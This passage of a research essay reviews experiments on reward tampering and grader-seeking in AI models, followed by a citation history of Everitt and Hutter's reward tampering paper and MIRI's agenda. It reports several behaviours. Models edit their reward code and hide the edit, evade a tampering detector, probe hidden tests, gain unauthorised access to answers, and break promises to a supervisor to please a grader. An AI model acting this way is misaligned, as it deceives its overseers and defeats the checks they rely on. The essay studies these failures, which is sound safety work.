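| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
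| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent disturbs the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it has nothing to gain from them. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbs them equally often, so its 6% rate isn't evidence that it has an incentive to do so. Approval alone accounts for much of the improvement over the standard agent. An agent that looks only one step ahead won't cross the room to reach a block, but it will grab one if gathering apples has brought it close.

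The second row is relevant to the common proposal to detect and punish tampering. The researchers trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. A new agent trained with the penalty in place eventually learned a form of tampering that the detector didn't recognise, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Taylor and colleagues had expected extra sensors to fail in a similar way.

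The experiment gave decoupled approval a very good supervisor, a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to foresee the consequences of actions the agent never takes. Uesato and colleagues also think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises the score specifically for queries about that same action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded by assistants is good.

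### From flattery to an edited reward

In the apple task, the blocks stood in the same room as the apples, so an agent could discover by accident that moving the blocks earned reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a language model would tamper with its reward if training had never rewarded it for doing so. They trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded progressively worse behaviour, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model a task in which it had access to a copy of the code that computed its reward.

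The model edited that code to raise its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to flatter made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The study shows that training on flattery, which exploits a flawed score, can lead a model to edit the code, which is reward function tampering. This happened very rarely, though, and the researchers had designed the training series to encourage that progression.

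### MONA

*MONA*, published in 2025 by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the approval half of the 2020 method to language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer scores each step with its long-term consequences in mind, and training adjusts each step using only that step's score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so training can reinforce a plan that sets up a later cheat, even if nobody understands the plan.

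In one of the three test environments, a model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward if it passes those tests. Suppose thorough tests get an approval of 0.6 and the program then passes half the time, while trivial tests get 0.4 and the program always passes. Ordinary training adds the approval to the expected reward for passing, which gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for thorough tests and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA counts only the approval at the first step, so the model learns to write thorough tests, and at the second step it learns to pass them.

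In another environment, a model processes loan applications under a biased reward. With ordinary training, it learned to pass sensitive information from one step to the next in a disguised form. The third environment is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. This is close to input tampering, although the camera controls the length of the episode instead of computing the reward. Agents trained with MONA learned none of these multi-step cheats.

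MONA doesn't protect against a single action that raises its own score, which decoupling addresses. It also limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. If the overseer based approval on the outcomes of similar past plans, later rewards would influence earlier steps again, and the incentive to prepare a cheat could return.

### Recent models and their graders

Language-model developers now train heavily on tasks with automatic graders, such as programming problems that come with tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of how recent models treat these graders. METR, which evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. The model's rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had recorded for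 any public model with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. Partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to reveal such behaviour.

The grader stayed intact in all these cases, but the models learned more about it than the designers intended, which makes it easier to score well without doing the task. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, using that knowledge this way is reward gaming.

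*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* covers both gaming and tampering. In its four test environments, language models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, to overstate their confidence, to copy text that scored well on automatic metrics, and to alter an exposed score. Only the last is tampering, because it changes the output of the reward function. In some cases the model's normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so designers who tracked only performance would not have noticed. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once learned.

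Researchers disagree about how far such habits spread. Anthropic found that learning to cheat on programming tasks could make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with open models. These models consistently learned to exploit their rewards, but only some evaluations showed severe misbehaviour in other situations, and the rates varied between models.

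In a later Anthropic experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues (August 2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated on many graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that they would grade the task, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. Training seems to have taught it behavior that depends on the presence of a grader.

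### Turner's objection

None of this shows that a trained system wants reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people had misread the role of reward in training. In the policy-gradient formula above, the feedback d only scales an update. It strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and the resulting network need not represent reward at all. A robot that gets points after delivering parcels may become good at delivering parcels without ever forming the concept of points.

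Turner's argument also depends on what the agent tries during training. Suppose the warehouse robot accidentally edits its price list once in ten billion steps, and trains for 100 million steps. The expected number of edits is then 0.01, so training will almost certainly never reinforce one, however much reward an edit would bring. If the robot later learns to foresee what editing the list would do, it will judge that result by the goals it has by then. Similarly, someone who knows that a drug would be intensely rewarding can still decline it, because they care about other things and expect the drug to change that.

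On this view, analyses of ideal agents assume their conclusion. AIXI maximises reward by definition, and so does the standard agent in Everitt and Hutter's first claim. The diagram correctly shows what would raise the objective, but not whether the trained policy pursues that objective.

A well-known case supports Turner. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else, so it had learned to pursue neither the coin nor the reward. A model that cheats doesn't necessarily pursue reward either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of their paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model may have learned to skip difficult tests without reasoning about how its reward is produced.

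The standard agents in the apple task are weak evidence against Turner's argument. They tampered in most episodes, but they had many chances to find the blocks, and training then reinforced what they did there, so Turner's argument allows for their learning to tamper.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards can be told apart only when the grader rewards something the developers don't intend. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

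The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, written as though some fact were true. Telling a model what the grader wants would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. The documents described what people or graders preferred but not how AI models responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

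At first they implanted one preference at a time, and this failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and taught it that European law preferred a certain programming style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. They therefore switched to teaching two opposed preferences at once:

1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f, and that users prefer the opposite style.
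2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks.
4. The gap is the rate of style f in the first copy minus its rate in the second.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. The change was much smaller for a version of Kimi K2.5 in which the training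 had produced less cheating.

They then applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the amount varied by evaluation. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so a general increase in responsiveness to authority does not fully explain the growth.

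The largest effect was in an evaluation of honesty, where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it then needs to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
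|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise differ between the two beliefs by a factor of about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The early version broke fewer promises than it had before reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets contain so much about honesty. The late version changed substantially only when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

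Some of the models' written reasoning is just as direct. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4. OpenAI has separately reported that reasoning about the situation beyond the task increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models.

Evidence from inside the networks is consistent with this. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

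### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Turner argues that training strengthens the computations that led to reward, so the outcome depends on which computations those are. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. They verified it across several training pipelines and models.

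*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related kind of accounting, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, to track traits that the reward doesn't target. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is

Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, w is how strongly training favours a response, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its responses, which earn 0.8 on average, while the others earn 0.5. If training favours responses in proportion to their reward, then w̄ = 0.53 and the covariance is 0.08 − 0.053 = 0.027. The trait's frequency rises by 0.027/0.53, or about 5 percentage points, in one round, although no designer set out to reward it.

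*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to explain why. Suppose 1,000 training episodes are split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in at most 100 episodes, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the limit for each trick falls to ten episodes, while the habit can still be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy model, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking can dominate by the end even if it was very rare at the start.

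Doing what the designers intend also works across tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from flawed graders. If 990 of 1,000 graders reward the intended behaviour, both habits earn the same reward from those graders, but reward-seeking earns more from the other ten. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's strawberry example, "whatever makes the button go down" matches even the mistaken labels.

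### How much of the objection survives

Turner is right that one can't infer a trained system's goals from its objective, as the coin-collecting agent and the early version of o3 both illustrate.

However, the objection looks weaker as a forecast about capable language models than it did in 2022. Its argument from exploration fits a robot that has to find its price list by chance. A language model has read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before reward training begins, so from the first episode it can reason about what a grader will reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* also showed that a model can tamper without any earlier reward for tampering. And o3's tendency to side with the grader grew with further training, as Everitt and Hutter's appeal to increasing capability would suggest.

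But a model can side with a grader without seeking control of it. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model that wants a high score has a reason to edit the score, but one that wants the grader to judge its work favourably may not. The experiments on style and honesty don't measure attempts to change the grader, so they can't distinguish these motivations. They also concern programming tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how often released models put the grader first.

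### Designs without a large-scale test

No published experiment appears to have tested either current-reward-function optimization or belief-based reward at scale. Uesato and colleagues discuss current-reward-function optimization as a related approach but didn't include it in their comparison. Kumar and colleagues hoped that others would use their platform to test designs meant to prevent tampering, including Everitt and Hutter's. The direct evidence for current-reward-function optimization still comes from the small board of rocks and diamonds. The closest evidence for belief-based reward comes from Prasad and colleagues, who used probes on a frozen copy of a language model.

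Ordinary language-model training does not test the first design, even though the reward function often stays fixed for long periods, because that function scores what the model has actually produced rather than futures the model predicts. If the model found a way to alter the function, training would reinforce the alteration. Such training relies on keeping the reward function out of the model's reach, which is the kind of defence Everitt and Hutter wanted to make unnecessary.

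## Continuation or restatement: citations, people and vocabulary

No version of the reward tampering paper cites the 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues, even though Everitt and Hutter revised the paper four times between August 2019 and March 2021 and changed its reference list. The later analysis may still owe something to MIRI's problem, because the agenda cites Everitt and Hutter, both groups drew on the same handful of older papers, and a few researchers had ties to both groups.

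### Five versions of one reference list

The versions differ in how they treat two works closely related to the agenda. Taylor and colleagues used Dewey's *Learning What to Value* for their general framework, and Demski's 2018 post takes the problem of environmental goals from the agenda by name.

| Version | The 2016 agenda | Dewey's paper | Demski's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second, August 2019 | No | No | No |
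| Third, 21 August 2019 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth, February 2021 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth, March 2021 | No | Yes | No |

The third version gives 19 August 2019 as the access date for Demski's post, two days before the version's own date. An online discussion that month probably prompted the visit. In it, a reader pointed out the overlap and Everitt agreed that the paper should have mentioned it. Footnotes added with the new references explain how the terms correspond. Everitt and Hutter's reward function tampering is Demski's "easy wireheading problem", their feedback tampering is the "hard" one, and their current-reward-function optimization is Dewey's observation-utility maximization.

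The authors noted the resemblance in these footnotes after they had finished the analysis. The footnotes are therefore good evidence that the two works overlap, but poor evidence that the earlier work influenced the later one, which is how people usually read a citation.

They do create a path back to the agenda, though. If each arrow leads from a work to one that cites it, the path is

Everitt and Hutter (2016) → the agenda (2016) → Demski (2018) → the reward tampering paper (21 August 2019).

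The citation chain starts and ends with Everitt and Hutter. It lasted until March 2021, when the reference list no longer included Demski's post or Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper on wireheading. The February text names both in one sentence as examples of work that calls similar problems "wireheading", so a single deletion could explain both removals.

The March list also omits Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, which the first versions had cited, even though Hutter's later work builds on it. Since the list omits two such obvious sources, the agenda's absence is weak evidence that it had no influence.

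In August 2019, Everitt and Hutter also cited De Blanc's paper on ontological crises, for the point that an agent's representation of the world may change as the agent learns. The March 2021 version of their paper no longer cites it, but develops the point into two formal claims about preserving or ignoring changes to the predictive model.

### MIRI papers that did make the list

The omission doesn't reflect a general neglect of MIRI, since the March 2021 list includes other work by two of the agenda's four authors, Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire. Both contributed to a 2014 paper on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Everitt and Hutter used that paper in 2019 as a source of cases in which an agent's reward function isn't private.

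Yudkowsky also co-wrote, with Nate Soares and others, a 2015 paper on corrigibility that influenced the analysis more. It defined corrigibility by four requirements. In their August 2019 text, Everitt and Hutter adapted three of them and left out the fourth, that the agent should not manipulate or deceive its users. They agreed that this requirement was desirable but thought deceit was less related to correcting a system and fit more naturally under reward tampering.

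In that case they adopted a MIRI definition, credited its source, and explained what they had changed and why. They did none of this with environmental goals. That contrast is better evidence that they weren't building on the agenda than the missing citation alone, because it shows how they wrote when they did build on earlier work.

The February 2021 text also refers to *Embedded Agency*, a survey by Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the environment it acts on, and suggests that reward tampering is one of them. So Everitt and Hutter did relate their problem to MIRI's research, but under a different heading from the one in the agenda.

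They may also have felt no need for the agenda because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, already served the purpose. It also came out in 2016 and discussed reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues noted a fair amount of overlap between the two papers. They described the other paper as more concrete and focused on practical problems in the machine learning systems of the time, while theirs spent more effort on unexplored topics. Everitt and Hutter cite *Concrete Problems* for reward hacking in every version. It was the more natural reference for readers who worked on reinforcement learning.

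### Eleven references

Two works that cite the same sources probably belong to the same tradition, even if neither cites the other. Taylor and colleagues' section on environmental goals cites only eleven works, so a reader can check them all.

Six papers are about learning goals or about agents that seize their own rewards: Dewey's, Hibbard's, Ring and Orseau's on the delusion box, Orseau and Ring's companion paper on self-modification, *Concrete Problems*, and Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper. The February 2021 text of Everitt and Hutter cites all six, and the March list drops only their 2016 paper.

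Three more are about learning a model of the world or extracting useful features from it. Taylor and colleagues needed these to build φ, the function that reduces a state of the world to a few numbers. One describes an agent that groups many states into a few clusters and explores by trying actions it hasn't yet taken in a given cluster. Another is the source for the idea that slowly changing features are useful. The remaining two are Hutter's AIXI book and von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic work on utility. None of these five works is on the March list.

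The two groups therefore share sources on the problem, but not the sources that Taylor and colleagues hoped would help solve it. One would expect this if both groups had inherited the problem from the same people. All the shared sources date from 2016 or earlier, so Everitt and Hutter didn't need the agenda to find them. Such overlap would also be hard to avoid, since anyone who writes about agents that fool their own sensors is likely to cite Ring and Orseau.

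### What the agenda owed to Everitt and Hutter

Influence is easier to show in the other direction, because Taylor and colleagues credit Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper with progress on environmental goals, specifically on the value-learning model.

They cite the same paper again under a different topic, "informed oversight", which asks how a person can reliably judge the work of a capable system. In one of their examples, a program that writes novels may be much less intelligent than its overseer and still plagiarize without being caught, because copying a book is easier than detecting the copy. They list Everitt and Hutter's agent among the relevant work. They thought that, given a good understanding of how to learn reward functions, this agent might behave much like a system that seeks a person's approval.

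So in 2016 MIRI regarded Everitt and Hutter as contributors to two of its eight topics, though they may not have seen themselves that way. MIRI could count earlier work as progress on its own problems even if the researchers had never heard of its agenda, and in this case the paper came first. But it would be surprising if Everitt and Hutter had never come across an agenda that discusses them twice. Everitt also co-wrote a 2018 review of the literature on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and Everitt and Hutter refer their readers to it. They probably knew of the agenda and didn't think they needed it.

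### From AIXI to causal diagrams

Both lines of work go back to Hutter's AIXI, the formal agent on which Ring and Orseau modeled the agents in their delusion box paper. Dewey and Hibbard were trying to fix a flaw in AIXI, and Taylor and colleagues describe their proposals as attempts to extend it so that it learns a utility function over states of the world.

Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in 2018 and was written at the Australian National University in Canberra, where Hutter also worked. The same year, Everitt and Hutter submitted a paper on the alignment problem for reinforcement learners that reason from their whole history. Everitt later described the reward tampering paper as the culmination of several years' work, and the thesis and the 2018 paper as earlier accounts of that work.

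According to Everitt, the work began as an attempt to categorize the problems of reinforcement learning and see which solutions applied to which. Everitt found ordinary causal graphs useful for this and used them in the thesis. It became clear only later that influence diagrams, which also mark the agent's decisions and utilities, gave a better foundation. The footnotes in the August 2019 text support this account by tracing several of its main designs to the thesis, where they had other names. Everitt therefore had many of the solutions before having the diagrams, and the paper largely restated Everitt's own earlier results.

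By February 2021 the title page listed two more authors, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, and all four worked at DeepMind. The acknowledgements name twelve people, including Hibbard, Orseau and Armstrong, who had shaped the problem years before. No one who wrote the agenda is named, though the list ends with "many others".

Several people connect the two groups:

- Armstrong had an affiliation with MIRI, co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper with Yudkowsky, and devised the condition on learning that Everitt and Hutter adapted in 2016.
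- Orseau helped invent the delusion box, wrote about interruption with Armstrong, and was an author with Everitt and Hutter of the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards.
- Ryan Carey published a paper through MIRI in 2018 on how a machine that learns a person's goals may still resist correction, and then worked with Everitt on the definition of the instrumental control incentive.

Everitt's 2016 paper on self-modification also grew out of a MIRIx workshop. These connections make it likely that ideas passed between the groups, but they don't show which ones. Corrigibility clearly did, since the papers say so, but there is no comparable evidence for the sandwich, the reference state or the slow features.

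### The discussion of August 2019

The best evidence of the paper's purpose is the online discussion that followed its release. Several of the forum's regular readers found the main idea familiar. One wrote that people there had discussed it in various forms for at least a decade, but thought a detailed formal treatment might persuade machine learning researchers to take it seriously. Another complained that researchers kept re-solving the same problems and worried that this was a sign that the field was unhealthy.

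A third participant suggested why this might happen. Researchers understood some technical parts of corrigibility but were stuck on other problems that seemed to need common sense or progress in philosophy. People with a new tool would therefore tend to apply it to the parts that others had already worked out.

A reader also questioned the phrase "perhaps surprisingly" in the paper's claim that one can change the objective of reinforcement learning so that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function. The paper itself observes that this change brings reinforcement learning closer to decision theory, and the reader noted that some people had studied decision theory for exactly this reason. A reply on the paper's behalf said that many reinforcement learning researchers do find the result surprising. The reader accepted this and admitted to having read the phrase as a claim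 of novelty. The version of 21 August omits the phrase.

Everitt replied that one of the main goals had been to find out whether reinforcement learning could be made safe, or whether safe general intelligence would require a rather different framework. The intended readers knew reinforcement learning better than the safety literature.

Everitt readily agreed that solutions to reward function tampering had been around for some time. But the explanations were scattered over many papers that used different formalisms, and the paper was partly an attempt to collect this "folklore" so that newcomers could catch up more quickly. Everitt said the new contributions were the common framework, in which each problem is an unwanted path and each solution removes that path, and the account of which solution deals with which problem.

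Everitt matched reward function tampering and feedback tampering to Demski's two problems, and said that input tampering, "sometimes called the delusion box problem", did not fit Demski's distinction. This matching of terms later went into the footnotes.

Demski's post is about environmental goals. Of the three kinds of tampering, input tampering, as with the printed sandwich in front of the camera, comes closest to that subject. Everitt acknowledged an overlap with the distinction between two kinds of wireheading but didn't connect the paper to the problem Demski had taken from the agenda. When looking for an older name for input tampering, Everitt thought of Ring and Orseau's.

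Everitt had first-hand knowledge and was conceding a point to critics, so there is no reason to doubt these statements. But nobody in the discussion asked about the 2016 agenda, and Everitt didn't mention it. The replies are good evidence of the paper's purpose but only indirect evidence of its sources.

One exchange shows how differently the two sides saw the problem. A reader objected that the model separates actions that affect the agent's goals from all its other actions, whereas in reality the two are mixed. Everitt answered that the separation is only a conceptual tool for telling wanted effects from unwanted ones. The agent doesn't rely on it, he said, and needs only query access to the reward function, which is easy to give to an agent embedded in its environment. This fairly answers the objection about tampering. For someone worried about environmental goals, however, it only moves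 the difficulty to the reward function, because query access helps only if that function is about the right things.

### Old terms and new

The table compares the agenda's terms with those of the reward tampering paper. Two terms match exactly if they have the same function in the same kind of theory.

| Taylor and colleagues | Everitt and Hutter | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion box | Input tampering | Exact, by the later paper's own statement |
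| Prior over utility functions | Prior over the intended settings, Θ_* | Exact |
| Value-learning model | Likelihood of the feedback | Exact |
| Reward hacking | Reward function tampering | Partial: the later paper uses "reward hacking" more widely |
| Incentive to conceal a defective objective | Instrumental goal of preserving the reward function | Partial: concealment is one way to preserve it |
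| Environmental goal | Intended reward, a function of the state | Partial: the same form, but with no method for specifying it |
| Closeness to a reference state | Belief-based reward | Partial: both score the agent's model of the world |
| Specifying the type of the world-state | None | Missing: the later paper assumes a suitable state |
| Slow features | None | Missing |
| None | Time-inconsistency | Missing |

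The exact matches in vocabulary are all for ideas that Dewey, Hibbard, or Ring and Orseau had published by 2012. Of the ideas that Taylor and colleagues added, the reference state has only a partial counterpart in the later paper and the slow features have none. The two papers' vocabulary, like their references, is most similar where both draw on earlier work.

Shared terms can also mislead readers. In the agenda, "reward hacking" means only taking over the reward mechanism, but Everitt and Hutter also use it for gaming a reward function that is still intact.

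The row on concealment comes from the agenda's introduction, where Taylor and colleagues observe that a system that knows its objective is defective has a natural incentive to hide the defect, because its current objective will probably go unmet if people replace that objective. This argument is behind the TI-considering agent and motivates the agenda's eighth topic, "averting instrumental incentives", which includes corrigibility and how to build systems without a default incentive to deceive their operators. The reward tampering paper is closer in method to this topic than to the fourth, on environmental goals.

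Taylor and colleagues also suggested a use for causal graphs in the agenda's sixth topic, on side effects. Suppose a system builds a house for a homeless family and strips the neighbours' houses for materials. The family's better life is causally downstream of the finished house, but the damage to the neighbours' houses is not. A system might use this difference to tell intended effects from unintended ones. Taylor and colleagues didn't apply the idea to rewards, and Everitt describes reaching causal graphs by another route.

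One might still argue that people who continue a line of work keep its terms, so that a new vocabulary points to an independent origin. Everitt's own habits count against this:

| Thesis, 2018 | August 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation optimization | Current-reward-function optimization | The same |
| Corruption-aware agent | TI-aware agent | TI-considering agent |
| Corruption-unaware agent | TI-unaware agent | TI-ignoring agent |
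| Integrated Bayesian reward predictor | Uninfluenceable reward modeling | Direct learning |

Three of these four ideas each had three names in three years, with no change of author. Hibbard's proposal was also renamed, from model-based utility functions to model-based rewards and then to belief-based rewards. A new name is therefore very weak evidence that an idea has a new origin.

### The case for continuation

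Taylor and colleagues thought that reward hacking stems from a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. If so, anyone who works out how to stop an agent from tampering with its reward is working on environmental goals, even if they don't use that term. Accordingly, the agenda counts Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper as progress on environmental goals, although the paper is about wireheading.

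The reward tampering paper is the sequel to that 2016 paper, and most of its parts correspond to parts of the earlier one. The true utility function u* became the intended reward function, the prior over utility functions C(u) became the prior over Θ_*, and the delusion function became the sensor settings Θ^O. If the earlier paper contributed to work on MIRI's problem, there seems to be little reason to deny that its sequel did too.

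The later work also arrives at the central difficulty in Taylor and colleagues' agenda. In their August 2019 text, Everitt and Hutter write that the reward model would need to "pinpoint the right concepts" in the agent's model, so that it rewards beliefs about actual diamonds and not beliefs about fake observations of them. They add that the agent may represent its sensors and the rest of the world with no clear boundary between them. They suggest that people could keep training the reward model on the agent's internal state, so that the reward function develops along with the agent's representation. They don't work out this proposal, and it would bring back the risk of feedback tampering.

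The same text's closing discussion returns to the ambiguous labels. It warns that an agent with good incentives may still fail if no amount of data can distinguish the truth from some other hypothesis, and it recommends revisiting this question for corrupted observations. A replica sandwich that fools every sensor is such a case.

### The case for independent restatement

The reward tampering paper could have come out almost word for word the same if nobody had written the agenda. Its treatment of reward function tampering comes from Schmidhuber, its TI-ignoring agent from Orseau and Armstrong, its belief-based rewards from Hibbard, its account of learning from Everitt's thesis and from Armstrong and others, and its diagrams from Everitt's work on incentives. All of these sources are outside the agenda. The one addition that might have depended on the agenda is the reference to Demski's post,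 and the paper was complete without that reference.

The same test gives a different result for Demski's 2018 post, which would have lacked its stated problem without the agenda. The post therefore looks like a continuation of the agenda, unlike the reward tampering paper.

The starting questions differ too. Taylor and colleagues wanted to move away from objectives that are part of a system's percepts. They reserved the word "utility" for objectives defined on the system's own model of the world, to distinguish them from reward. Everitt wanted to know whether one could keep reinforcement learning and make it safe, a question with its own history. The two ended up close, because an agent that scores predicted states with a known function is what a decision theorist would call a utility maximiser. The August 2019 text acknowledges this.

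Finally, the first two versions mention neither Demski nor Dewey. Someone consciously continuing MIRI's work on environmental goals would have known about a MIRI researcher's post with "Environmental Goals" in its title, and wouldn't have needed readers to point out the connection.

### Which reading fits better

The argument for continuation shows that the two groups had the same problem, but not that one got it from the other. Its strongest point, the 2016 paper, is a link within Everitt and Hutter's own work. The argument for independence is right about the agenda but overstated if it implies that the two groups found the same problem by chance. They had read the same papers, and the agenda's authors had read Everitt and Hutter.

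The evidence best fits the view that the reward tampering paper continues Everitt and Hutter's earlier research, which MIRI had counted as progress on environmental goals, and that it took nothing specific from the agenda. This also explains the pattern of matches in the table. The later paper develops the value-learning model, which the earlier one had begun. It explains much more fully how feedback should bear on the goal, and again assumes a suitable state and a suitable prior.

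The case for continuation would be much stronger if a letter, draft or recollection from one of the authors showed, for example, that the agenda had prompted Everitt to add input tampering to the list of problems. The public record contains no sign of that. The reward tampering paper traces the problem to Ring and Orseau and the solution to Hibbard, all of whom wrote before the agenda existed.

Later researchers took up the agenda's problem more than its proposal. Demski kept the problem but not the reference state, and Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Demski's posts. Christiano and colleagues revisited the slow, predictive features but didn't adopt them.

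### What a citation count would miss

Counting the works that cite the agenda would misjudge its legacy. None of the five versions of the reward tampering paper cites it, so the count would miss their shared sources, the MIRI papers that Everitt and Hutter did use, the path through Demski's post, and the agenda's earlier citation of Everitt and Hutter. It would also miss the pointers problem, which the agenda influenced through an intermediate source. And it would fully count the citation by Christiano and colleagues, which accompanies their reasons for not pursuing the agenda's proposal.

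Citations understate an idea's influence when the idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source, and eventually without knowing the source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and his description partly fits this case. By 2019 the idea that an agent should judge changes to its goals by its current goals had become what Everitt called folklore, and some of the forum's readers treated it as something everyone knew. Everitt and Hutter partly reversed the process by tracing the idea back to Schmidhuber, Omohundro and Dewey.

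Merton's term doesn't fit the agenda, however. It applies when an idea becomes so widely used that people forget where it came from, and the slow features and the reference state never came into common use in research on reward tampering. The danger that a system will fool its own sensors did become common knowledge, but the agenda took that idea from Ring and Orseau.
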